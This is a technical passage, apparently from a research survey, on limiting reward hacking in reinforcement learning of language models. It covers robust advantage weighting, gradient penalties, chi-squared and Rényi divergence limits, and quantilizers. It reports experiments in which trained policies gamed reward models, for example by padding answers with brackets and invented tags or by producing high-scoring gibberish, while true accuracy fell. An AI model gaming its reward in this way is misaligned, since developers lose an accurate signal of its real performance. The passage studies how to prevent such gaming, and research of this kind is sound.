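| Ranks, evenly spaced from −2 to 2 | −2 | 1.43 | 3.43 | 2 |
| Biweight | −1.62 | 1.20 | 2.82 | 0 |

GRPO's standardisation already limits the weight of the reward-hacking response itself. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses. If one reward rises by a large amount Δ, the group mean rises by Δ/G, so that response ends up about Δ(G − 1)/G above the mean. The standard deviation grows to about Δ√(G − 1)/G. The advantage is the ratio of the two, about √(G − 1), however large Δ is.

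The outlier pushes the advantages of all the other responses toward −1/√(G − 1), or −0.378 here. The differences among them shrink toward zero, so the update discourages the response that scored 7 almost as strongly as the one that scored 1. A smaller outlier compresses these differences less, although its own advantage is nearly as large. If the hack scored 20 instead of 1,000, its advantage would be 2.49 and the other seven advantages would span a range of 1.07.

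Replacing only the mean with a robust centre does not solve this. Centring on the median while dividing by the standard deviation stops the update from discouraging all seven ordinary responses, but their weights are so close to zero that the model learns almost nothing from them. Dividing by the MAD restores their differences but gives the hack a weight of nearly 500. Li and colleagues prove in their dual-channel paper that this dilemma arises whenever the weights are proportional to the distance from a robust centre, with one scale for the whole group. A sufficiently extreme reward then either gets an unlimited weight or removes almost all difference between the other weights.

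The paper bounds each response's influence by passing its distance u through the function u/√(1 + (u/κ)²) before computing the scale. The function is close to u for moderate distances and never exceeds κ. The researchers tested it on 5,000 saved groups of 16 responses, scored by a learned reward model, by shifting one reward in each group. At the largest shift, 16 standard deviations, ordinary standardisation inflated the scale by a factor of 28.2 and kept only 3.5% of the contrast among the untouched responses. With the robust centre and the bounded function, the scale grew by a factor of 1.9 and 52% of the contrast remained. The extreme response still reduces the contrast among the others because it enters the shared scale at the function's maximum value.

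### Slowing a hack and stopping it

Under every weighting in the table except the biweight, the hack still gets the largest weight in the group, because the weights never decrease as the score rises and the hack has the highest score. These weights also add up to zero, so the largest must be positive unless all of them are zero. The update therefore makes the hack more likely each time it appears in a sample.

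A bounded weight can therefore slow a hack without reversing it. In the earlier calculation of how a hack spreads, capping a 10-point lead at 2 points meant that the hack reached even odds after 230 updates instead of 46. The delay helps if the developer stops training in time. The cap also helps if the hack is so rare that training samples it only a few times, because it prevents a single sample from dominating an update.

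Ranking removes even the distinction between large and small leads. A response that beats the second-best by 0.01 points gets the same weight of 2 as one that beats it by 993. This reduces the influence of an enormous error, but it increases the influence of slight ones, such as a small bonus for length, whenever they decide which response comes first.

The biweight stops the direct reinforcement by giving the hack a weight of zero, but this protection has three limits. First, it treats a rare, excellent response like a hack, since both have high scores. Second, it encourages moderate outliers most. With a cutoff of 9 MADs, the weight peaks at about 4 MADs from the median, so a hack that scored 12.5 in this group would get a weight of 2.58, the largest available. Third, a weight of zero does not make the hack rarer. That takes a negative weight, which requires evidence other than a high score.

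The biweight fails once hacks are the majority. Suppose a group has rewards of 1, 2, 3, 996, 998, 1,000, 1,002 and 1,004, where the last five are hacks. The median is 997 and the MAD is 6, so any reward more than 54 points from 997 gets no weight. The three honest responses contribute nothing to the update, which only trains the policy to prefer the hacks that score best.

### Clipping the batch gradient and clipping each response

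Most implementations of PPO also limit the length of the gradient. If the batch gradient g is longer than a limit C, the algorithm multiplies it by C/‖g‖. This prevents a huge step, but it scales every response's contribution by the same factor, so the gradient's direction stays the same.

For example, suppose seven responses each contribute a two-dimensional vector of length 1 pointing north, and an outlier contributes a vector of length 1,000 pointing east. The sum points 0.4 degrees north of due east. Clipping the sum to length 1 doesn't change its direction, so the outlier still determines nearly all of the update's direction. If the algorithm instead clips each response's vector to length 1 before adding them, the sum points 8 degrees east of due north.

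Per-response clipping applies a bounded weighting of the Huber type to the length of a response's whole gradient contribution instead of to its score, so it also covers responses whose ∇ log π is unusually long. It requires much more work or memory than ordinary training, because it needs a separate gradient for every response, while training software normally computes the gradient of the average loss in one pass. Limiting the advantage adds far less overhead, because the advantage is a single number that is available before any gradient is computed. Both forms of per-response clipping also bias the gradient, which can affect where training converges.

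### When a baseline changes only the variance

A robust centre may seem to weaken a hack by itself, but an ordinary baseline cannot do that on average. For any number b that does not depend on the response y,

E_π[b ∇ log π(y|x)] = b ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all responses. Over many samples, the hack therefore gains just as much as it would with no baseline at all.

The group mean does depend on the response, since each response's own reward is part of it. This turns out to be harmless because

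U_i − (mean of all G) = ((G − 1)/G) × (U_i − mean of the other G − 1).

The mean reward of the other responses in the group is a valid baseline, so including a response's own reward in that mean only shrinks the expected gradient, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight.

No such identity holds for the median. In a group with an odd number of responses, let a and b be the two middle rewards among the responses other than i, with a below b. The median of the whole group is then a if U_i is below a, b if U_i is above b, and U_i itself in between. Subtracting the median gives response i a weight of zero if U_i is between a and b, and otherwise a weight of U_i minus the nearer of the two. On average, the update therefore follows a slightly different reward that is flat in the middle. If a is 4 and b is 5, rewards of 4.2 and 4.8 both become 0, while 1,000 becomes 995.

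With pass/fail rewards and groups of three, this flat stretch removes the signal whenever one of the other two responses passes and the other fails. This multiplies the expected gradient for a prompt by 1 − 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. The gradient is half its usual size at p = 0.5 and about 90% of it at p = 0.05, so training gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Leaving the response out of its own median avoids the distortion, and Li and colleagues' dual-channel paper defines a version of its robust centre that does this. Li and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not extend to a bounded function of U − b. Once the weight is no longer linear in the reward, the choice of baseline affects the expected gradient as well as the noise.

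### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

The first detailed evidence that extreme weights harm policy gradients came from simulated robots. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) trained policies on eight control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. It measured outliers mainly with kurtosis, the ratio of a distribution's fourth central moment to the square of its variance.

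On the first step after each new batch, the gradients had more and more extreme values as training went on. The researchers traced this to the advantages, because the gradients stayed light-tailed throughout training when each was divided by its advantage. The extreme advantages were mostly negative, which they attribute to the critic overestimating the value of some actions. Reward hacking involves the opposite tail, where a response scores far too high.

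On later steps with the same batch, the probability ratio ρ became a second source of outliers. These policies choose continuous actions from a Gaussian, and the ratio of the new Gaussian to the old one can be heavy-tailed if the new one is even slightly wider. If its standard deviation is 10% larger, the tail of the ratio falls roughly as t^−5.8. PPO's clipping rules counteract this second source but do not address outliers in the advantages. When Garg and colleagues also clipped the negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

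They then replaced PPO's clipping of the probability ratio, the critic's loss and the gradient norm with geometric median-of-means. They computed one gradient per block of samples, which avoids computing one for every sample. On seven of the eight tasks, the robust version did much better than PPO without clipping and came close to full PPO without surpassing it. They judged the policies by the same reward used in training, so the experiments tested stability and could not have revealed reward hacking.

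### Median and rank weights in language models

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) applies the median and MAD to GRPO with very small groups. It samples one extra response so that the group has an odd number, computes the weights, and drops the median response, whose weight is zero. The method is meant to prevent sign flips, in which one unusual reward moves the mean past the rewards of other responses, so that training discourages responses it would otherwise have encouraged. In a control experiment, reversing the signs of 5% of the advantages during training lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

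Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics.

| Responses per prompt in the gradient | GRPO | Median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92% | 83.54% |
| 4 | 81.34% | 84.01% |
| 8 | 84.53% | 84.60% |

The gain almost disappears at eight responses, where the mean is already fairly precise. With Qwen2.5-7B on harder problems, the median version raised accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8% at two responses and from 75.8% to 77.0% at eight. Extra sampling does not seem to explain the results, because accuracy at two responses was only 79.68% when Kim sampled an additional response but kept the mean and dropped the response with the weakest advantage.

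The rewards in these experiments came from checking answers and could only be 0, 1.5 or 2 on the grade-school problems, so none were extreme. With so few possible values, more than half of a group can have the same reward. The MAD is then zero, and the formula divides by only the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, for example, a lone correct answer worth 2 points would get a weight of 20,000. The experiments tested stability and accuracy in small groups, not reward hacking, and Kim says it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to learned reward models.

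Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) used learned reward models in *GOPO*. They argue for using ranks because a reward model fitted to comparisons should order responses more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction-following, with eight responses per prompt. The rank version reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

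GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses at matching points in training. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank version won between 52% and 61% of comparisons on summaries and between 46% and 59% on chat. The chat results contradict the paper's claim that the rank version is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops.

Part of the speed probably comes from larger steps. For a group of eight, the squared rank weights average 1.71, while squared standardised advantages always average 1. Choi and colleagues show that this increases the random part of the gradient and expect the KL divergence to rise faster, as it did in their runs. Comparing the methods after the same number of steps therefore favours the rank version, and comparing them at equal KL divergence would be fairer. The judge's verdicts are some evidence that the gains were real, but the experiments did not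 test overoptimisation because they did not track whether a gold reward eventually fell.

### Robust centres under injected noise

In the multi-agent paper that uses the adjustable family of ψ functions, two language models answer a mathematics problem, criticise each other's answers and then revise their own. The algorithm uses ψ only to estimate the centre of the rewards, by median-of-means with a robust centre in place of each block's average. It then subtracts this estimate from every reward and divides by the ordinary standard deviation, so even a redescending ψ does not give an outlier a small weight in the gradient.

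In their multi-agent paper, Li and colleagues test the method by adding noise to the reward model's scores. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. In the most favourable comparison, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 22.5% to 32.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Each problem is worth 2.5 points, so the model answered four more correctly. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model improved by only 0.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not improve on MATH500, and in one configuration it fell from 16.7% to 10.0% on another competition set.

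The noise had no connection to what a response said, so these results say nothing about reward hacking.

The dual-channel method, which adds the bounded function, gave similar results in actual training. With a learned reward model, its reward side alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.0 points. The complete method raised it by 4.0 points, so most of the improvement depended on the other half, which robustly averages each response's token probability ratios. The benchmarks check answers exactly, so the gains reflect better mathematics, not just a higher proxy reward. But the researchers did not train long enough, or deliberately weaken the reward model, to test whether the method delays overoptimisation.

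### Penalising the gradient's length

Two further methods have been tested directly against reward hacking, and neither simply caps the weight of an extreme score. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy changes the score a lot, and that the reward model is more accurate where the proxy reward is flatter.

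For each update, the algorithm computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance factor, estimates how the squared length of the gradient is changing, and the algorithm uses this estimate to correct the update. The correction can change the direction of the step, whereas clipping the batch gradient only shortens it. In one set of runs, computing the second gradient raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was still small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

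The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. A small language model with access to the correct solution judged the mathematics answers for the second column, and a program checked them for the third.

| Training | Chat, 3B model: win rate | Mathematics, judge as reward, 1.5B model: accuracy | Mathematics, exact check as reward, 1.5B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
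| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The judge experiment is a clear case of reward hacking. In similar runs with a smaller policy, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy collapsed, and the policy filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm grew as this began. With the gradient penalty, accuracy stayed high even without a KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter results come from single runs, but the order was the same over three runs with the smaller model, with accuracies of 20.7%, 24.2% and 41.0%.

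The theory behind the method is weaker than the results. The proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar actions, and neither assumption fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this. A bounded reward can create such a maximum. If every response in a group uses a hack that earns the judge's top mark, all the advantages are zero, so the gradient vanishes and the penalty has no effect. The method must therefore prevent the hack from spreading, as it apparently did here.

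### Weights that use more than the score

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives each response its own weight based on how easily its advantage could change sign. A reward model's last layer computes w · h, where h is the response's feature vector and w is a vector of weights. A response's advantage is therefore w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. If w is wrong by a vector of length at most ε, the advantage can be wrong by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The method moves each advantage towards zero by this amount, and past zero if it exceeds the advantage's magnitude.

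For example, suppose two responses each have an advantage of 3, and their feature vectors are at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. At ε = 0.5, the first gets a weight of 2 and the second gets −2. The update therefore discourages the response with the more unusual features, even though the scores are the same. No increasing function of the score can give a top-scoring response such a negative weight. Reversals are common because Ono and colleagues choose ε so that a fixed share of the batch changes sign, 40% in one set of runs.

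They evaluated the method with a gold reward. On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained policy's summaries beat human-written ones in 60.0% of comparisons, against 21.0% under Dr. GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, the proxy reward kept rising as the gold reward collapsed. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under Dr. GRPO but stayed near 60% with the new weights. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the method did no better than Dr. GRPO on summaries (66.0% against 66.9%) but did better on chat (48.6% against 26.9%).

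The large gain on Pythia may be partly due to a weak baseline. In a similar summarisation experiment with a Pythia model of the same size and the same gold reward model, Ackermann and colleagues reached 62.2% using GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty. Differences in the proxy reward models or the length of training could also explain the difference in results.

The method also fails to limit some very large errors. The ratio |A|/‖h − h̄‖, which determines a response's weight, depends only on the angle between h − h̄ and w. If a hack moves the features exactly in the direction that the reward model rewards, the ratio reaches its maximum, and the update keeps most of the hack's advantage, however large it is. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that one large error can also cause sign flips elsewhere in the group. Their weights did not replace the KL penalty either. When they reduced β from 0.01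 to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the new weights.

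## Limiting how far the policy may raise any response's probability

A policy can gain from a very rare error only by producing it far more often than the reference policy does. Developers can therefore leave the reward as it is and penalise large density ratios more heavily than the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues suggested that another form of regularisation might succeed where the KL penalty fails. Several candidates now have proven guarantees, but most of these only bound the error a policy can collect, which is weaker than showing that the true reward will not fall.

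### Stronger measures of divergence

Write w(y) for the density ratio π(y|x)/π0(y|x). The KL divergence averages log w over the policy's responses, so a ratio of a million counts only twice as much as a ratio of 1,000. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[w] − 1 = E_π0[(w − 1)²].

The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, averages a power of the ratio and then takes a logarithm:

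D_α(π‖π0) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_π[w^(α−1)].

For a given pair of policies, the Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the log of the largest ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Limiting the divergence at infinite order therefore caps this ratio for every response.

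Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1% and scales the others down evenly.

| Measure | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.08 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 4.6 |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | 7.7 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 9.2 |

### A limit on the gain in error

The chi-squared divergence limits how far a policy can raise the average error. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ under π0, then

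E_π[X] − E_π0[X] = E_π0[(w − 1)(X − μ)] ≤ σ√χ².

The equality holds because w averages one under π0. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the factors' root mean squares. The argument requires finite variance but not light tails, and it allows any dependence between error and quality.

In the earlier Pareto example, with P(X > t) = t^−3 and c = 10, the policy gave a total probability of 10/t to errors above t and gained about 15 points. As t rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the policy's KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0024 nats, but its chi-squared divergence rises from about 10^5 to 10^7. A chi-squared penalty therefore increases as the policy targets rarer, larger errors. The smallest chi-squared divergence that achieves the same gain is about 660.

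A chi-squared penalty also gives the objective a maximum. The optimal policy must score at least as high on the objective as π0, which has no penalty, so its gain must be at least its penalty, βχ². Together with the limit above, this means the gain cannot exceed σ²/β. At β = 0.05, this limit is 15 points for the Pareto error, and the optimal policy gains 5.2. Under a KL penalty, the gain had no limit at any β.

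This protection fails when the variance is infinite. If the tail falls as t^−1.5, the chi-squared divergence of the same construction is about 100/√t, which goes to zero as t grows, so the failure returns. Higher Rényi orders tolerate heavier tails because order α requires a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). This is 2 for α = 2 and 4/3 for α = 4, so order 4 protects against this tail. A hard cap requires only a finite mean.

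The limit is also loose for policies that have moved far from π0. Because log(1 + χ²) is never smaller than the KL divergence, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from π0 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000, and the guarantee allows a gain of 148 standard deviations.

The divergence is also hard to estimate from samples. At t = 100,000, the policy produces an extreme error once in 10,000 responses, and each such error has a density ratio of about 10^11. A developer who estimated the divergence from 1,000 responses would usually see no extreme errors and conclude that the policy had hardly moved. Training is less vulnerable because the gradient weights each response by U − 2βw, minus a baseline, so any sample that includes the reward for an extreme error also includes the penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about ten billion points and the reward is about 150,000.

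### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a hard cap called quantilization. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a goal that leaves out some of what their operators care about. Its example of such a maximiser is an agent that pursues stock-market profits and accidentally crashes the market.

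A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. Each of these responses becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and all others get zero probability. This gives the highest mean proxy reward possible for a policy that raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

The cap limits every kind of harm at once. For any cost h(y) that is never negative,

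E_π[h] = E_π0[w h] ≤ E_π0[h] / q.

Suppose the reference policy π0 produces a hack once in a million responses, and each hack does 1,000 points of harm, for an average of 0.001 points per response. With q = 1%, the policy's expected harm is at most 100 times that, or 0.1 points, however wrong the reward model is. The limit is proportional to the reference policy's average harm, so if π0 already does half a point of harm per response, the limit is 50 points.

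Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, since it can make no response more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy. This is why it avoided the severe form of the failure under heavy-tailed error.

The cap has to apply to the probability of the whole response, because a policy allowed to make each token 10% more likely can make a 1,000-token response about 10^41 times more likely.

### The optimal policy under a stronger penalty

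Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest mean proxy reward when D_α may not exceed a fixed limit. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring responses, the density ratio is proportional to

max(0, U − t)^(1/(α−1)),

where the threshold t depends on the limit. At order 2, the ratio rises in a straight line above the threshold, and at order 4, as a cube root. At infinite order, it is the same for every response above the threshold, which makes the policy a quantilizer. Under a KL limit, the ratio grows exponentially with the score.

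In the three-response example from the introduction, response A has V = 0, B has V = 1, and C is nonsense with V = −1, but the reward model gives C a score of 5. With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal density ratio is 1 + (U − λ)/(2β), or zero if that is negative, where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

| β (chi-squared penalty) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean U | Mean V |
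|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The same β gives the two penalties different strengths, so the fair way to compare them is by the best result each can reach. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.31 under the KL penalty and at 0.71 under the chi-squared penalty. When the penalty is weak enough, the policy still puts most of its probability on the nonsense response.

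Zhang and colleagues also bound the proxy reward. If the score's distance from its mean under π0 has a sub-Weibull tail with parameter θ and scale C, then every policy satisfies

E_π[U] − E_π0[U] ≤ C(2^(1/θ) [D_α + k]^(1/θ) + 2),

where k depends only on α and θ. For θ = 1/2, the limit grows with the square of the divergence, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz limit grows exponentially with D_2. The constants are large, however. With those in the proof, the bound at order 2 and θ = 1/2 allows a gain of about 335C even when the policy is identical to π0. The sub-Weibull condition also excludes all power laws, so the theorem does not cover the Pareto example, although the Cauchy–Schwarz argument does.

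Zhang and colleagues conclude that a Rényi limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but their theorem bounds only the gain in proxy reward. In the last row of the table, the proxy reward rises by just 4.66 points, while the true reward falls from 0.28 to its minimum.

### From proxy gain to true reward

A guarantee about the true reward requires an assumption that connects it to the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that U and V have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the reference policy. U and V can still differ by any amount on responses that π0 almost never produces.

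Let u and v be the gains in proxy and true reward, each measured in its own standard deviations under π0. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

v ≥ (u − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak against the worst possible true reward, and derive the exact worst case:

v ≥ r·u − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − u²).

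This follows from splitting the standardised true reward into r times the standardised proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The square of the proxy's movement, u², plus the square of the remainder's movement is at most the chi-squared divergence, χ². At worst, all of the divergence that doesn't go into raising the proxy could go into lowering the remainder.

The second bound is tighter, but both are positive for exactly the same policies, those with u greater than √((1 − r²)χ²). The two methods therefore certify the same policies as free of reward hacking, but they rank the rest differently.

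In the three-response example, r is 0.47, so the guarantee requires u to exceed 0.88√χ². This holds at β = 0.17, where u equals √χ², but not at β = 0.05, where u is 0.85√χ² and the true reward has fallen below its starting value. When the penalty is strong enough that every response keeps some probability, the density ratio is linear in the score, and the gain in true reward is exactly Cov_π0(V, U)/(2β). A positive correlation under the reference policy then ensures improvement. The KL penalty does not ensure this, because its exponential ratio can make a single overrated response outweigh all the others.

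In the Pareto construction, heavy tails make the condition demanding. At t = 1,000, the policy gains about 17 standard deviations of error with a √χ² of 316. If nearly all the variation in the proxy comes from this error, certifying that policy would require a correlation above 0.998. Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation does not constrain behaviour the reference policy never shows, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

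### Errors from too little preference data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the chi-squared divergence to a different source of error, having too few comparisons. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses is accurate on average over those responses. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its average error on another policy's responses grows at most in proportion to √(1 + χ²).

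The χPO algorithm changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), replacing log w with w + log w, where w is the density ratio. This corresponds to penalizing the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,000.

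Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. A safe one has probability 1/2 and reward 0.5. Two rare ones have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and one earns 1 and the other 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and earns 0. The data quite often contain neither rare response, so the fitted reward can confuse the two. When it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO produces the bad rare response 96% of the time and χPO 0.5% of the time.

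Increasing β mostly fixes DPO's failure in this case. At the best β, about 0.145, DPO gives the safe response 94% of the time and loses 0.03 points relative to always giving it, while χPO at β = 0.05 loses 0.003. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to extend DPO's failure to every β.

With enough data, χPO provably does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded by some R, so it does not address heavy tails, and its error bound contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The proof also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If raters share a preference for long answers, χPO will learn that preference more precisely as data increase. A later variant, *SquareχPO* (2025), adapts the method to private or corrupted preference data.

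### Training with chi-squared and Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders 1 to 10, where order 1 is the KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by imitation and then ran GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, with four responses per prompt. The proxy reward came from a reward model with half a billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a stronger one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. To make the tails heavy, they applied the power transformation mentioned earlier, with exponents of 6, 8 and 10.

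With these transformed scores and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off.

Every run used β = 1, which favours the higher orders. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the same β gives a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1. A run using the KL divergence with a larger β would show how much of the benefit comes from how the higher orders treat large ratios and how much comes from a stronger penalty overall.

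The artificial tails are also an imperfect test of the theory. The transformation stretches very low scores as well as very high ones, and the averages of e^(−0.4U) that Zhang and colleagues quote as evidence of heavy tails measure the low ones. GRPO's usual standardisation would also limit any response's advantage in a group of four to √3 (about 1.73), however extreme its score.

The training objective also differs from the one in their theorem, because they subtracted βD_α from the reward instead of fixing a limit on D_α. With truly heavy-tailed rewards, this objective has no maximum. A policy that produces only responses scoring above t has a Rényi divergence of log(1/F̄(t)) at every order, where F̄(t) is the probability of such a score under π0. Under a heavy tail, this divergence grows more slowly than t, so for any β, raising t eventually makes the reward exceed the penalty by an arbitrarily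 large amount. The chi-squared penalty avoids this for errors with finite variance because it omits the logarithm.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a heavy Weibull tail to the proxy scores, and the gold reward again stayed stable. They list only orders of 2 and above for this test, so there is no KL run for comparison. The noise was also unrelated to the response's content, so the policy could not exploit it.

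They then tested penalties of order 1, 2 and 4 against the attack that produces high-scoring gibberish, training Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts. With the KL penalty, the gold reward eventually fell, but at orders 2 and 4 it rose together with the proxy reward and approached a plateau. The excess of extreme scores was smallest at order 4. The gold reward model, an older OpenAssistant model, was given the decoded response without the prompt, so its score could not reflect whether the response answered the question. In both sets of runs, the evidence that responses improved is another reward model's score.

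Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the weight of each penalty separately, which makes the comparison fairer. Their language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward, with five runs per setting.

| Penalty | Median gold reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 16.94 | 0.07 |
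| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | – |

Either penalty prevents the collapse, and the difference between them is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The chi-squared penalty was more consistent, and across the experiments it tended to work over a wider range of weights. The reward errors in this experiment were natural, so a small difference is expected if ordinary reward models have light tails.

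Their other experiments, on simulated control problems, show that the penalty's effect depends on which probabilities it compares. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the reference policy's actions, and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence in the policies' actions alone gave a true reward of about −75,000, no better than the reference policy's roughly −73,000. Penalising divergence in both the situations the policies reach and the actions they take raised it to about −48,000. The two penalties coincide for a language model that gives a single response, but they can differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

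### What a ratio cap forbids

A cap on the density ratio applies equally to rare correct answers and rare hacks. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a cap of 100 limits the success rate to one in 1,000, however reliable the reward is. Reaching a 50% success rate would take a cap of 50,000, which would also allow a one-in-a-million hack to make up 5% of responses. Raising the success rate to 50% produces a KL divergence of only 5 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 25,000. If cheating is more common than honest success under π0, as it can be on hard programming problems, any cap low enough to keep cheating rare will keep honest solutions even rarer.

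Dropping a harmless habit can also require a large density ratio. If 99% of the reference policy's answers open with a greeting, a policy that learns to omit it needs a density ratio of 100. Small per-token changes also multiply over a long response. If each of 500 tokens contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.02, which is about 0.01 nats of KL, the whole response has a KL divergence of about 5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 20,000. A policy that has changed its style only slightly can therefore look as extreme as one that has made a single rare response thousands of times more likely.

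A ratio cap is most useful when good responses are already fairly common under π0 and hacks are very rare, because a modest cap then leaves room for improvement. Developers can make good responses more common by training longer on demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. They could also periodically reset the reference policy to the trained one, but the caps then multiply. Three rounds with a cap of 100 allow a response's probability to rise by a factor of a million, which is enough for a one-in-a-million hack to become the usual response.

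## The bias that robustness introduces

Limiting extreme scores helps when those scores are wrong but introduces an error when they are correct. That error can affect the estimated average reward, the point to which training converges, or the ranking of policies.

### Error in an estimated mean

Suppose an estimator moves every value above B down to B, and every value below −B up to −B, before averaging. A value z outside these limits changes by |z| − B. This is less than |z|, which is less than z²/B because |z| is greater than B. Values inside the limits stay the same. Averaging over the whole distribution gives

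|E[clipped Z] − E[Z]| ≤ v/B, where v = E[Z²].

*Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for vectors. If the average of |Z|^p is at most M^p, the bias is at most M^p/B^(p−1). With a finite fourth moment (p = 4), doubling the cut-off B therefore divides this bound by eight, instead of by two as with a finite second moment. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) derives a bias of the same order for the Adam family of optimisers, which developers commonly use to train language models.

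For an estimator that moves extreme values to the cut-off, the limit v/B on the bias is four times larger than necessary. Since (|z| − 2B)² is never negative, |z| − B is at most z²/(4B), so the bias is at most v/(4B). A distribution whose only extreme value is 2B reaches this limit. If the estimator instead replaces extreme values with zero, its bias can come arbitrarily close to v/B.

A higher cut-off reduces the bias but allows a single value to move the average further. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a clipped average of N values is at most, up to constant factors,

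σ√(ℓ/N) + Bℓ/N + v/B, where ℓ = log(4/δ) and σ is the standard deviation.

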